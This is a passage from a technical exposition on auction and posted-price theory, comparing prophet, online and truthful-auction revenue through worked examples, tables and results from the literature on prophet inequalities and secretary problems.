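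A common condition, a monotone hazard rate, excludes such heavy tails. The hazard rate at p is the density of values at p divided by the probability of a value of at least p, and the condition requires that it never fall as p rises. For the equal-revenue buyer it is 1/p, which falls. *Beyond Regularity* (2024) notes that with one buyer and a monotone hazard rate, the best price earns at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the average value. The exponential distribution attains this bound. If its average is 1, a price p earns p × e⁻ᵖ, which peaks at 1/e when p = 1.

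This floor is lower than the 0.5 in the first row of the table, so the seller loses a smaller fraction with an equal-revenue buyer whose cap is low than with an exponential buyer. The loss becomes extreme only when values range over several orders of magnitude.

The loss also depends on there being only one item. If the same buyer wants many items and values each independently, their total value becomes easy to predict. Hart and Nisan give a short proof that, as the number of items grows, the revenue per item from selling them all as a bundle at one price approaches the average value of an item.

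### Two sales with a ratio of one half

If h = e, the equal-revenue buyer values the item at 2 on average and pays 1, so the prophet ratio is 1/2. The ratio for revenue is nearly the same in the earlier sale, where a sure value of 1 is followed by a value of 1/ε with probability ε. The prophet earns 2 − ε in that sale, and an online seller earns 1.

| Revenue | Equal-revenue buyer, h = e | Sure value, then long shot (ε → 0) |
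|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 |
| S | 1 | 2 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| O | 1 | 1 |
| O/P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strategic factor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Online factor | 1 | 0.5 |

In the long-shot sale, private values don't reduce the revenue of a seller who has both buyers present. The seller can offer the item to the second buyer for 1/ε and, if refused, sell it to the first for 1. This earns the prophet's 2 − ε in expectation. Neither buyer gets any surplus, because each has only one possible positive value and the seller charges exactly that.

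Two sellers who each earn half of a prophet's revenue should therefore try to close the gap in different ways. The seller facing the equal-revenue buyer would earn much more by knowing better what that buyer would pay, but gains nothing by gathering buyers together, changing their order or waiting. The seller facing the long shot gains nothing from information about the current buyer, and can earn more only by approaching the second buyer before committing to the first.

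The h = e sale is also the worst case when the loss is measured as an amount instead of a fraction. Hartline shows that when values are at most h, a suitable random price keeps the seller's average revenue within h/e of the buyer's average value. If the buyer is equal-revenue with values between h/e and h, the seller loses exactly h/e on average even at the best price. For h = 100, this buyer's value averages 73.6 and the seller's revenue averages 36.8. An equal-revenue buyer on the wider range from 1 to 100 gives a much worse ratio, 0.178 instead of 0.5, but the seller loses only 4.6 on average, so a low prophet ratio need not mean a large loss.

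### Uniform buyers, for welfare and for revenue

Most markets have some of each loss. The table compares the welfare and revenue results for the earlier example of two buyers with values uniform between 0 and 1.

| Two uniform buyers | Welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| S | 2/3 | 5/12 |
| A | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| O | 5/8 | 25/64 |
| O/P | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| S/P | 1 | 5/8 |
| O/S | 15/16 | 15/16 |

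Once the seller has to respect private values, not knowing the second buyer lowers the achievable result by one sixteenth, whether the goal is welfare or revenue. The prophet ratios, 0.94 for welfare and 0.59 for revenue, make arrival in sequence look far more harmful to a revenue seller, but the difference between them comes entirely from S/P.

For revenue, O = 25/64 is the square of A = 5/8, and O = A² holds for any number of buyers with uniform values. Suppose the seller expects revenue R from the buyers after the next one. Offering the next buyer a price p gives total expected revenue of p(1 − p) + pR, which is highest at p = (1 + R)/2, where it equals p². A decider who sees the values and expects J from the later buyers has an expected result of (1 + J²)/2 with one more buyer. With a single buyer, R = 1/4 and J = 1/2, so R = J². If R = J² at one stage, adding a buyer makes the best price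 equal to the new J and the new revenue equal to its square, so the relation holds at every stage. The opening price is therefore A.

With two buyers, the online factor O/S is 15/16 for both welfare and revenue, but this equality is a coincidence of having two buyers. With three, the factor is 0.927 for welfare and 0.910 for revenue.

### Both obstacles in one sale

In the sales so far, the two routes through the identity have given the same cost for each obstacle. They give different costs when the equal-revenue buyer and the long shot are in the same sale. Let the first buyer have an equal-revenue value between 1 and e, and the second be the same long shot as before, with a small ε.

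- **P.** With probability ε the long shot comes in and the prophet earns 1/ε, which contributes 1 on average. Otherwise the prophet charges the first buyer's value, which averages 2. So P = 1 + 2(1 − ε) = 3 − 2ε.
- **S.** With both buyers present, the seller asks the second for 1/ε and, if refused, sells to the first at any price from 1 to e, for an average of 1. So S = 1 + (1 − ε) = 2 − ε, and a check with virtual values confirms that no truthful mechanism does better.
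- **A.** Waiting for the second buyer is worth 1 on average. The first buyer is always worth at least 1, so a decider who sees the value takes it every time, and A = 2.
- **O.** The seller offers the first buyer a price p between 1 and e. This earns 1 on average from the first buyer, and with probability 1 − 1/p the item remains for the second, who brings in 1 on average. The total is 2 − 1/p, which is largest at p = e. So O = 2 − 1/e, or about 1.63.

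As ε goes to zero, P tends to 3 and S to 2, and the prophet ratio tends to 0.544.

| Route | Strategic factor | Online factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through S: private values first | S/P = 0.667 | O/S = 0.816 | 0.544 |
| Through A: sequential arrival first | O/A = 0.816 | A/P = 0.667 | 0.544 |

On the route through S, private values account for a loss of one third and sequential arrival for a further 18%. The calculation along the route through A is also correct, but it swaps the two figures.

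This happens because the two constraints interact. Each alone costs the seller 1. Private values reduce the first buyer's average payment from 2 to 1. Sequential arrival makes a decision-maker who sees the values give up the long shot, because the first buyer's value is always at least the expected value of waiting. If the two losses added up, the online seller would earn 3 − 2 = 1, but the seller earns 1.63.

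The missing 0.63 comes from cases where the first buyer refuses the item. When nobody else is coming, expected revenue from the equal-revenue buyer is 1 at any price between 1 and e, so the seller has no reason to prefer a high price. With the long shot still to come, a high price is better because it leaves the item unsold more often. At p = e, the first buyer refuses with probability 1 − 1/e, or 63%, and the seller can then offer the item to the second buyer. A decider who sees values never reaches the second buyer, while a seller who cannot see them often does. Private values therefore offset some of the harm from sequential arrival, so whichever constraint is added second appears to do less harm.

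In this sale, how much of the loss comes from private information depends on what the seller already has to cope with. It may be more useful to ask what the seller could change. Either gathering both buyers in one room or learning each buyer's value on arrival, alone, raises revenue from 1.63 to 2, a gain of 0.37. Doing both raises revenue to 3, so the second change adds 1. For a seller who can make only one change, the relevant factors are O/S for gathering the buyers and O/A for learning their values, both 0.816 here. These factors come from different routes, and their product is not the prophet ratio.

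### The same effect in ordinary markets

One might suspect that this ambiguity needs a contrived example. It doesn't: many uniform buyers are enough.

| Uniform buyers | O/P | Through S: strategic, online | Through A: online, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.625, 0.938 | 0.938, 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.816 | 0.900, 0.906 | 0.947, 0.861 |
| 100 | 0.972 | 0.990, 0.982 | 0.991, 0.981 |

With 100 buyers, which obstacle causes the larger loss depends on the route. On the route through S, private values account for a loss of 1.0% and sequential arrival for 1.8%. On the route through A, private values account for 1.9% and sequential arrival for 0.9%.

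Blumrosen and Holenstein (2008), in *Posted Prices vs. Negotiations*, found that in a large market with n uniform buyers, the best auction earns about 1 − 2/n and the best sequence of individual prices earns about 1 − 4/n. P is n/(n + 1), or about 1 − 1/n, and since O = A², A is about 1 − 2/n. Each constraint alone therefore costs about 1/n, but the two together cost about 3/n. Unlike in the sale with the long shot, the constraints make each other worse, and whichever is added second appears to cost about twice as much as the first.

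Competition explains the difference. When all the buyers are present, the one with the highest value has to pay at least the second-highest value. In a large market these two values are close, so the seller loses little revenue by not knowing the buyers' values. A seller who meets buyers one at a time cannot use one buyer's bid to set another's price, and so loses the benefit of this competition.

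The online factor O/S falls from 0.938 with two buyers to about 0.894 with five or six, then climbs to 0.982 with a hundred. In *Sequences of Take-It-or-Leave-It Offers*, Sandholm and Gilpin report that the revenue from such offers approaches that of Myerson's auction in a similarly uneven way. They also show that buyers' choices become more complicated if the seller may return with another offer.

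Charging every buyer the same price lowers revenue further. Blumrosen and Holenstein put the best fixed-price revenue at about 1 − (ln n)/n. With 100 buyers whose values are uniformly distributed, it is 0.945, compared with 0.963 for the best sequence of prices and 0.980 for the best auction. The additional loss from using a fixed price is about the same as the loss from sequential arrival.

For some distributions, the order of the constraints makes no difference. Suppose each buyer's value is at least x with probability 1/xᵏ, for every x ≥ 1 and some k > 1. A buyer's virtual value is then 1 − 1/k times the actual value. Expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, so private values multiply the seller's expected revenue by 1 − 1/k whether the buyers are all present or come one at a time. Since the strategic factor is the same on both routes, the online factor must be too.

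For k = 2 and a large number n of buyers, P is about 1.77√n. Blumrosen and Holenstein find that the best auction earns about 0.88√n and the best sequence of prices about 0.7√n. The strategic factor is 0.5, the online factor is about 0.80, and the prophet ratio is about 0.40. Both losses persist as the market grows, unlike with uniform buyers, because the highest value stays well above the second-highest.

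A smaller k means a heavier tail and a lower strategic factor, which is one third at k = 1.5 and one eleventh at k = 1.1. At k = 1, the formula 1/xᵏ becomes 1/x, the equal-revenue distribution without a cap, and the factor is zero.

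## Revenue guarantees measured against the best truthful auction

The sale to an equal-revenue buyer showed that no pricing rule can guarantee a seller a fixed fraction of P in revenue. Yet many papers give posted prices that guarantee half of "the optimal revenue", or 63% of it. These results are consistent because the optimal revenue in such theorems is usually S, the revenue of the best truthful auction with everyone present. S is already reduced by the loss from private values, which is the loss that can make revenue an arbitrarily small fraction of P.

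The proofs still involve a prophet, but this prophet collects virtual values instead of actual values.

### Revenue from one more sale

Suppose a buyer's value has distribution function F and density f, so a price of p sells with probability 1 − F(p). If the seller lowers the price by a small amount d, the probability of a sale rises by about f(p)d, and each extra sale brings in about p. But with probability 1 − F(p) the buyer would have paid p anyway and now pays d less. Dividing the net gain by the extra probability of a sale gives

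φ(p) = p − (1 − F(p))/f(p).

This is the virtual value of a buyer whose value is p. It is negative when the seller would lose more on the other sales than this one brings in.

For a buyer with a finite average value,

∫ φ(v) f(v) dv = p(1 − F(p)),

where the integral runs over all values v ≥ p, because φ(v)f(v) is the derivative of −v(1 − F(v)). So the expected revenue from a posted price equals the buyer's expected virtual value, counted only when the buyer buys.

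Roger Myerson's theorem extends this to auctions. With the other buyers' reports fixed, buyer i in a truthful auction faces a single price, the lowest report that would win. If values are independent, the other reports contain no information about vᵢ, so the formula above applies at that price. Averaging over the other reports and summing over buyers gives the theorem: a truthful mechanism's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner, provided that losers pay nothing. A lottery is a random price, so the theorem covers lotteries too.

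The most any truthful auction could earn is therefore the average of the highest virtual value, counted as zero when every virtual value is negative. An equal-revenue buyer has a virtual value of 0 below the cap h and of h at the cap, which the buyer reaches with probability 1/h. The average is therefore 1, the value of S found earlier.

### Ironing

A distribution is regular if the virtual value φ never falls as value rises. In that case, the seller can sell to the buyer with the highest virtual value whenever it is positive, and a buyer never loses the item by reporting a higher value. Equivalently, a distribution is regular if the revenue curve R(q), the revenue from the price that sells with probability q, is concave, since φ is the slope of this curve.

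Regularity fails easily in a mixed population. *Revenue Gaps for Static and Dynamic Posted Pricing of Homogeneous Goods* (Dütting, Fischer and Klimm, 2016) gives an example in which a buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 4 with probability 4/5, and uniform between 4 and 10 otherwise. The virtual value is 2v − 5 below 4 and 2v − 10 above it, so it drops from 3 to −2 at 4. An auction that favoured the highest virtual value would choose a buyer with value 3.9 over one with value 4.5, so the buyer with the higher value would do better to report 3.9.

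Myerson's remedy, called ironing, replaces φ with a constant over a range around the drop. In this example, every value between about 3.28 and 5.78 gets an ironed virtual value of about 1.55. Ironing replaces the dip in the revenue curve with a straight line, and a seller can reach any point on the line by randomizing between the two prices at its ends. A truthful mechanism's expected revenue is at most the winner's expected ironed virtual value. The two are equal if the mechanism treats all values within an ironed range alike, as a posted price does if it is outside the range or at one of its ends.

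### Turning virtual values into prices

Chawla, Hartline and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-parameter Mechanism Design and Sequential Posted Pricing*, describe a sale of one hotel room to two guests whose values are independent and uniform between $100 and $200. The virtual value is 2v − 200, which is uniform between 0 and 200. The reduction to a stopping problem works as follows:

1. Replace each value by a prize Zᵢ = max{φᵢ(vᵢ), 0}, using ironed virtual values if necessary. In the hotel sale, each prize is uniform between 0 and 200.
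2. Let a gambler and a prophet play for these prizes. The prophet averages E[max Zᵢ], which by Myerson's theorem is S, here $133.
3. Choose thresholds for the gambler. A single threshold of S/2 guarantees half of S, by the argument given earlier for welfare. The best thresholds are the gambler's expected prizes from continuing, here 100 for the first guest and 0 for the second.
4. Offer each buyer the lowest price at which the virtual value reaches the threshold. The thresholds of 100 and 0 become prices of $150 and $100.
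5. A buyer accepts exactly when the gambler would accept the prize, so the seller's expected revenue equals the gambler's expected prize, here $125.

The hotel earns 94% of S, the average revenue of the best truthful auction. The prophet of the original problem, who charges the higher of the two values, would average $167, and the hotel earns 75% of that. The 94% figure leaves out the $33 that even the best auction loses because the guests' values are private.

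S and O for revenue are in effect what P and A would be if the virtual values were the actual values, so O/S is at least one half by the prophet inequality. The sale with a sure value followed by a long shot reaches this limit. The worst online factor on the route through S is therefore one half for revenue, as it is for welfare.

A common threshold on virtual values can mean different prices for different buyers. Suppose buyer A's value is uniform between 0 and 100 and buyer B's is uniform between 0 and 200. S is about 64.6, and a threshold of S/2 gives prices of about 66 for A and 116 for B. The seller would refuse 110 from B but accept 66 from A, which a seller interested in welfare would never do. These prices earn 85% of S and 50% of P if A arrives first, and 96% of S if B does.

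### Who compared revenue with what

*Prophet Inequalities for Cost Minimization* (2022) credits Chawla, Hartline, Malec and Sivan with extending the 2007 reduction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues from welfare to revenue. The two papers measure revenue against different benchmarks.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues measure revenue against the best fixed price in hindsight and do not use virtual values. With one item, that price is the highest value, so the benchmark equals P and no constant-factor guarantee is possible. When the seller does not know how many buyers will come, their guarantee shrinks like 1/log h, where h is the ratio of the highest possible bid to the lowest.

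Chawla, Hartline and colleagues compare posted prices with Myerson's auction, which earns S. When the seller cannot choose the order of arrival, they use Samuel-Cahn's threshold and guarantee half of S, for one item or for k identical ones. When the seller can choose the order, a different argument guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63%:

- Let qᵢ be the probability that Myerson's auction sells to buyer i, and let pᵢ be the price that buyer i would accept with probability qᵢ.
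- With regular distributions, no truthful mechanism that sells to buyer i with probability qᵢ can earn more than pᵢqᵢ from that buyer, so S is at most the sum of the pᵢqᵢ.
- Offer these prices from the highest to the lowest until somebody accepts. If all the prices were equal and the qᵢ added up to 1, somebody would accept with probability at least 1 − 1/e. Unequal prices can only help, because the highest come first.

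In the hotel sale, this rule offers both guests the room at $150 and earns $112.50, or 84% of S. The rule does not use the continuation value, so it misses the gain from cutting the price for the last guest.

These guarantees depend on which groups of buyers the seller can serve together. If the only requirement is that every subset of a permitted group is also permitted, posted prices may earn only a fraction of order log log n/log n of S, even if the seller chooses the order in which to approach buyers.

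Any better guarantee for the gambler carries over to revenue in the same way. For buyers who arrive in random order, *Prophet Secretary* (Esfandiari, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2015) uses thresholds that fall during the sale to guarantee a fraction that tends to 1 − 1/e as the number of buyers grows. It also proves that no rule can guarantee more than 0.75. A single threshold cannot guarantee more than half, even in random order.

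In *Beyond Worst-Case Online Algorithms via Input Subsampling*, Banerjee, Jiang and Munagala (2026) consider a list of prizes that each turn up independently with the same probability. For any one turnout rate, some list limits the gambler to about half of the prophet's result, but no list can do so at two different rates. If one rate is half the other, the gambler can secure at least 51.3% of the prophet's result at one of them. When the prizes are buyers' virtual values, this means that a list of buyers that is almost the worst possible on busy days cannot also be almost the worst on days with half the turnout.

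The reduction normally requires the seller to know every distribution well enough to compute virtual values. *Prophet Inequalities with Limited Information* shows that the seller needs less information when all buyers have the same regular distribution. The buyer with the higher value then also has the higher virtual value, so the seller can run a rule designed for welfare directly on the values. The seller only has to add a step that turns away buyers with negative virtual values, either before running the rule or after it picks a winner. In both cases, a rule that guarantees a fraction α of the prophet's welfare also guarantees a fraction α of S.

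### One price for every buyer

With identically distributed buyers, some single price, which *Pricing Public Goods for Private Sale* (2013) calls the prophet price, guarantees at least half of S. A shop may prefer a single price because customers dislike seeing others pay less, but airlines and hotels often adjust prices to the remaining stock and time. Dütting, Fischer and Klimm work out exactly how much a fixed price can lose when a seller has k identical goods and n buyers arrive in turn, each wanting one.

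For any distribution, the best fixed price earns at least 1/(2 − k/n) of what the best changing prices earn. For regular distributions it earns at least

E[min{X, k}]/k,

where X is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability k/n. As n grows, this falls towards 1 − kᵏ/(eᵏk!), which is roughly 1 − 1/√(2πk). No better guarantee is possible in either case.

| Goods k | Regular, n = 2k | Regular, n very large | Any distribution, n = 2k | Any distribution, n very large |
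|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.972 | 0.960 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The proof for regular distributions relaxes the seller's problem so that at most k goods sell on average, not in every run. This ex ante relaxation can earn more than any truthful mechanism. With one good and two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, it earns 1/2 while S is 5/12. With identical regular buyers, the solution to the relaxed problem is to offer everyone the same price p, which each buyer accepts with probability q of at most k/n. If the real seller posts p, the only loss comes from runs in which more than k buyers accept. This loss is largest when q is k/n, and it shrinks as k grows because total demand becomes more predictable.

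For irregular distributions, the relaxed solution may need a lottery over two prices. A seller who randomly draws one of the two prices separately for each buyer still gets the same guarantee as for regular distributions, but a seller who fixes one price for everyone may not. Suppose there are 10 goods and 20 buyers. Each buyer nearly always values a good at 1, but has a tiny chance of a value so large that a high price earns 1/2 per buyer on average. A fixed price of 1 earns 10, and so does the high price. Charging the first ten buyers the high price and the last ten a price of 1 earns 5 + 10 = 15.

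The guarantees also hold against S, and even against the ex ante relaxation. So in the worst cases, the best changing prices bring in almost as much revenue as the best auction, and nearly all the loss comes from fixing the price rather than from meeting buyers one at a time.

These results assume identical distributions. When buyers' distributions differ, a single price can guarantee only about 38% of the revenue from changing prices if the distributions are regular, and as little as 1/n if they are not.

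### When one buyer's value reveals another's

Myerson's theorem relies on independence to ensure that the other buyers' reports contain no information about vᵢ. *Sequential Posted Price Mechanisms with Correlated Valuations* shows what can happen without it. In a rescaled version of its example, two buyers always have the same value, which is equally likely to be m, m/2, m/3 and so on down to 1. The average value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which grows like ln m.

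When both buyers are present, the seller can sell the item to one of them at the value the other reports. Neither buyer can affect their own price, so the auction is truthful, and it collects the full value every time. S therefore equals P. A posted price of m/a sells to a given buyer with probability a/m, so it earns 1 in expectation. Two offers together earn at most 2, even if the second price depends on the reply to the first. This is at most 27% of S for m = 1,000 and 14% for m = 1,000,000, and the share tends to zero as m grows.

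This loss comes entirely from limiting the seller to posted prices, which elicit only a yes or a no, and not from buyers arriving in sequence. Without that limit, an online seller could ask the first buyer for a value without offering a sale, then charge the second buyer that amount. The first buyer gains nothing by lying, so this mechanism is also truthful, and O equals P.

Even under milder forms of correlation, posted prices cannot guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal auction's revenue. The same paper shows this with smooth, symmetric distributions that satisfy regularity, a monotone hazard rate and affiliation, which roughly means that a high value for one buyer makes high values for the others more likely. Myerson's auction is still optimal under these conditions, but the best possible guarantee for posted prices depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest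 possible values.

Asking some buyers for their values, as in the two-buyer example, helps when correlation is limited. If each buyer's value depends directly on at most d others, the seller can guarantee a fraction of order 1/d of the best truthful revenue this way. The seller gives up any sale to the buyers it asks, so with unlimited correlation among n buyers the guarantee falls to order 1/n. If each buyer's price can depend on everyone else's reports, the seller can guarantee a constant fraction, about 0.088, but it then needs reports from buyers who have not yet arrived.

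### Several items

A buyer who might want different items can't be described by a single number, so the formula for φ doesn't apply directly. For buyers who each want one item and value each item independently, Chawla, Hartline and colleagues imagine a separate copy of the buyer for every item. The copies compete with one another, so Myerson's auction earns at least as much from them as any deterministic truthful mechanism earns from the real buyers. Posted prices for the copies also work for the real buyers, who choose their favourite item at those prices, and guarantee 1/6.75, or about 15%, of the best deterministic truthful mechanism's revenue.

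The guarantees are higher for a single unit-demand buyer. *Benchmark-Tight Approximation Ratio of Simple Mechanism for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2026) shows that pricing all items at the same ironed virtual value guarantees one third of an upper bound on the best truthful revenue, where the bound comes from linear-programming duality. One third is the best ratio this pricing rule can guarantee against that bound, though its ratio to the best truthful revenue could be higher.

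S is not a useful benchmark if a buyer's values for different items can be correlated. In *A Multi-Dimensional Online Contention Resolution Scheme for Revenue Maximization*, Chawla, Christou and colleagues (2024) note that even with one buyer and two items, no simple mechanism can guarantee any positive fraction of the optimal revenue. They therefore use a weaker benchmark, the best "buy-many" mechanism, which lets buyers make several purchases from the seller's menu and so prevents the seller from charging more for a bundle than for its parts.

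Online sales can be compared with the best truthful auction through the ex ante relaxation and online contention resolution, which turns a plan that respects supply only on average into one that respects it in every run. For one item, suppose the plan sells to buyer i with probability xᵢ, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The seller aims to sell to each buyer with half the planned probability. Earlier buyers then take the item with probability at most 1/2, so it is still available for buyer i at least half the time. The seller can therefore sell to buyer i with probability xᵢ/2 at the planned price and earn half of the plan's revenue.

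With several items, a buyer whose favourite bundle is partly sold out may switch to something else. This may bring in less revenue and cause other items to sell more often than the plan allows. Chawla, Christou and colleagues address the lower revenue by raising prices on the remaining items, which recovers part of the revenue if valuations are subadditive. They withhold some items at random to limit the excess sales.

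The resulting item prices earn at least order 1/log m of the ex ante item-pricing revenue, where m is the number of items, and at least order 1/log² m of the best buy-many revenue. When each buyer wants only one item, the prices earn half of the ex ante item-pricing revenue. For XOS buyers, the fraction of that revenue cannot be better than order 1/√(log m), even though fixed item prices guarantee half of the prophet's welfare for any number of items.

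## Buyers with private arrival times, hidden identities or linked values

When a buyer's value is the only private information, a seller who knows the distributions can use posted prices to achieve as much welfare online as one who sees every value, so O = A. Even when the seller cares only about welfare, O can fall below A if buyers also choose when to arrive, conceal who they are, or know something that changes what the item is worth to others.

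### Choosing when to arrive

In the secretary problem, n candidates arrive in random order and an employer tries to hire the best one. The employer learns only how each candidate compares with earlier ones and must accept or reject each immediately. A seller who knows nothing about the distribution of values faces the same problem when trying to serve the highest bidder. If the seller succeeds with probability p, the seller gets at least p times the highest value on average, and only slightly more than that if the highest value is far larger than all the others.

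The best rule rejects the first n/e candidates and then hires the first who beats everyone before. It hires the best candidate with probability 1/e, or about 0.368. But candidates who can choose their position will not arrive in random order, because early ones would rather come later and late ones would rather come sooner. With 1,000 candidates, the first 368 have no chance of being hired, number 369 has a chance of 1 in 369, and the last has a chance of about 1 in 2,700.

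Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Secretary Problems via Linear Programming*, remove the reason to move by requiring that the rule choose every position with the same probability p. Let fᵢ be the probability of hiring the candidate in position i when that candidate is the best of all. Two limits apply:

- fᵢ ≤ ip. The candidate in position i is the best so far with probability 1/i, and the employer cannot yet tell the best so far from the best overall.
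- fᵢ ≤ 1 − (i − 1)p. The employer must not have hired anyone earlier.

The chance of hiring the best candidate is the average of the fᵢ. Write x = np for the chance that the employer hires anybody. For large n and x between 1/2 and 1, the highest average that these limits allow is

1 − x/2 − 1/(4x),

and there is a rule that achieves it. The expression is largest at x = 1/√2, where it equals 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. Dividing by 1/e gives an incentive factor of 0.80.

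The optimal rule hires nobody 29% of the time, and it sometimes hires a candidate who is worse than an earlier one. Late candidates are rarely the best so far, so the rule must accept some lower-ranked ones to give them the same chance as the others. It accepts the last candidate if they rank first or second, and with probability 0.41 if they rank third. An employer who insists on hiring someone must set x = 1, and one who refuses to hire anybody worse than an earlier candidate cannot set x above 1/2. Either requirement lowers the success rate to 1/4.

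Equal chances remove the incentive to change position only for candidates who don't know how they rank. Someone who knew they were the best would have almost no chance in the first position but a 50% chance in a position about 71% of the way through.

In many sales, buyers can arrive late but cannot arrive before they hear of the item. Buchbinder, Jain and Singh, in *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, therefore require only that the chance of selection never rise from one position to the next. The best success rate is then 1/(2√e), about 0.303, or 82% of 1/e. Their auction charges the winner the highest earlier bid. They show that honest bidding is best whatever the others do, and that a buyer who believes every ranking of the buyers' values is equally likely gains nothing by delaying.

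### Buyers who can wait

These losses arise because each buyer wants an immediate answer. Parkes considers buyers who stay for a while and get nothing from the item after they leave. Suppose six buyers come. The seller observes the first two bids, then sets the price at the higher of the two. The first buyer values the item at 6 and stays until period 7. The next three arrive in periods 3, 4 and 6 with values of 2, 4 and 8. If all buyers bid honestly on arrival, the price is 6 and the buyer with value 8 wins. But if the first buyer waits until period 5 to bid, the first two bids are 2 and 4, so the price is 4 and the first buyer wins with a gain of 2.

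The seller can fix this by giving early bidders a chance to win too. When the watching phase ends, the seller offers the item to the highest bidder so far, if that bidder is still present, at a price equal to the second-highest bid. In the example, the first buyer bids honestly and wins at a price of 2. If the highest bidder has already left, the seller sells, as before, to the next buyer who bids at least the highest earlier bid. This auction is truthful about both values and times, as long as nobody can claim to have arrived before they did, and for large n it guarantees 1/e of the highest value. No online rule can guarantee more, so the incentive factor for the guarantee returns to 1.

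| What buyers can do | Chance of serving the top bidder | Share of 1/e |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, arrival times are fixed | 0.368 | 1 |
| Arrive late or misstate departure, with no use for the item after leaving | 0.368 | 1 |
| Arrive late, and want an immediate answer | 0.303 | 0.82 |
| Take any position | 0.293 | 0.80 |
| Take any position, and the seller must always sell | 0.250 | 0.68 |

The route through S does not separate the loss caused by private arrival times from the loss caused by not knowing the future. If everyone is present from the start, nobody has an arrival time to hide, and a second-price auction always serves the top bidder, so S = P and the whole loss appears in O/S. Only the route through A shows that up to a fifth of the online optimum, or a third if the seller must always sell, is lost because buyers choose their arrival times.

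Some loss can remain even when buyers are patient. Parkes also describes an ice-cream seller who can make one cone an hour and must sell it before it melts. Two buyers, with values of 100 and 80, are there for both hours, and a third, with a value of 60, comes only for the second. If the seller runs a second-price auction each hour, the buyer with a value of 100 wins in the first hour and pays 80, but could pay 60 by waiting until the second hour to bid. The seller can remove this incentive by charging each winner the lowest bid that would have won at any point during their stay, provided buyers cannot claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they do. Selling each cone to the highest remaining bidder on these terms guarantees at least half of the best possible welfare, whatever the sequence of buyers.

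No deterministic truthful auction can guarantee more than half here, but an online algorithm that ignores incentives can guarantee about 0.618. Incentives therefore reduce the guarantee by at least 19%. If buyers can also pretend they will stay longer, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee any constant fraction.

### Hiding who is at the counter

*Identity-Truthful Online Decision-Making* studies a seller who knows the distribution of every buyer's value but not the order in which buyers arrive. The seller sees the current buyer's value and has to decide before learning who the buyer is, and so which distribution the value came from. The seller learns the buyer's identity afterwards and can use it in later decisions.

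The paper's small example has two buyers:

- Buyer A's value is 2 with probability 0.3, 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7.
- Buyer B's value is 7 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.8.

A seller who recognises the buyers should always sell to B, which yields 2.8 on average. If A comes first, even a value of 2 is less than B's average, and if B comes first, even a value of 1 is more than A's average.

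If the seller can't see which buyer has arrived, it should accept a 7 and refuse a 0. A value of 2 can come only from A, so the seller should refuse it and wait for B. A value of 1 is harder to judge because it could come from either buyer, but it is seven times as likely under B's distribution as under A's. If it comes from B, only A is left. So it can make sense to accept 1 and refuse 2, which the seller can't do by setting a price.

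| Decision on the first buyer | A comes first | B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 1 and 2 (a price of 1) | 2.38 | 2.80 |
| Accept 2, refuse 1 (a price of 2) | 2.56 | 2.59 |
| Refuse 1 and 2 (a price of 7) | 2.80 | 2.59 |
| Accept 1, refuse 2 | 2.62 | 2.80 |

To get the best guarantee across both orders, the seller always refuses 2 and accepts 1 with probability 7/13, which yields about 2.70 in either order. The best random price is 1 with probability 1/3 and 7 otherwise, and it yields 2.66. A non-price rule also does better when both orders are equally likely. Accepting 1 and refusing 2 then averages 2.71, while the best price averages 2.695.

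The earlier argument for prices swapped the values that a rule accepts for an equally likely set of higher ones, which did not affect later buyers, but here the swap changes who the later buyers are. A rule that refuses 1 and accepts 2 turns away B more often and A less often, so the buyer still to come is more often A, the less valuable one.

Hiding identities lowers the result from 2.80 to 2.70, even if the seller sees every value. Making values private as well lowers it to 2.66, because a buyer with a value of 2 would claim 1 if the seller accepted only the lower value. The prophet averages 3.01 in this market, so the online optimum achieves 93% of P and the best identity-truthful pricing rule achieves 88%.

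Hidden identities can reduce the seller's guarantee more in other markets. Suppose A is worth 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, while B is worth 1/ε with probability ε and 1 otherwise. The online optimum is close to 2 for small ε, but a deterministic seller who cannot tell the buyers apart can guarantee only 3/4 of it. Over all markets, the best guarantee for identity-truthful rules is strictly above one half of the online optimum and at most 0.81. The proven margin above one half is only 0.000001, but a seller who never learns identities can guarantee exactly one half, so learning them after each decision has some value. It is still unknown whether prices can match the best identity-truthful guarantee over all markets.

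### When one buyer's information changes another's value

One house buyer may know about the local schools, and another may know that the roof is sound. Each would value the house differently after hearing what the other knows. Economists model this with interdependent values. Each buyer i has a private signal sᵢ, and a publicly known function vᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ) maps all the signals to buyer i's value. Mauras, Mohan and Reiffenhäuser (2024), in *Optimal Stopping with Interdependent Values*, study online sales with such values, where the signals are drawn independently from known distributions.

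They distinguish two sorts of buyer. A myopic buyer uses the item immediately, so only signals that have already arrived affect its value. A far-sighted buyer keeps it, perhaps to resell, so later signals matter too.

With n far-sighted buyers, no online rule can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/n of the prophet's welfare. In the example that proves this, every buyer's value depends only on the last buyer's signal, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Buyer i values the item at 2ⁱ if this signal is at least 1 − 1/2ⁱ, and at 0 otherwise. The first case has probability 1/2ⁱ, so each buyer's value averages 1. The seller learns nothing about the values until the last buyer arrives, when it can no longer sell to the earlier ones, so every rule that always sells yields exactly 1 on average. The prophet sells to the latest buyer with a nonzero value and averages (n + 1)/2. The ratio is therefore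 2/(n + 1), or 1/5 with nine buyers.

Incentives cause none of this loss. An online seller can give the item to any buyer without asking for a signal, so O = A = 1. When all the buyers are present, the seller can ask the last buyer for the signal and give the item to whoever values it most. The last buyer pays 2ⁿ if they win, and the others pay nothing. The last buyer cannot gain by lying, so S = P.

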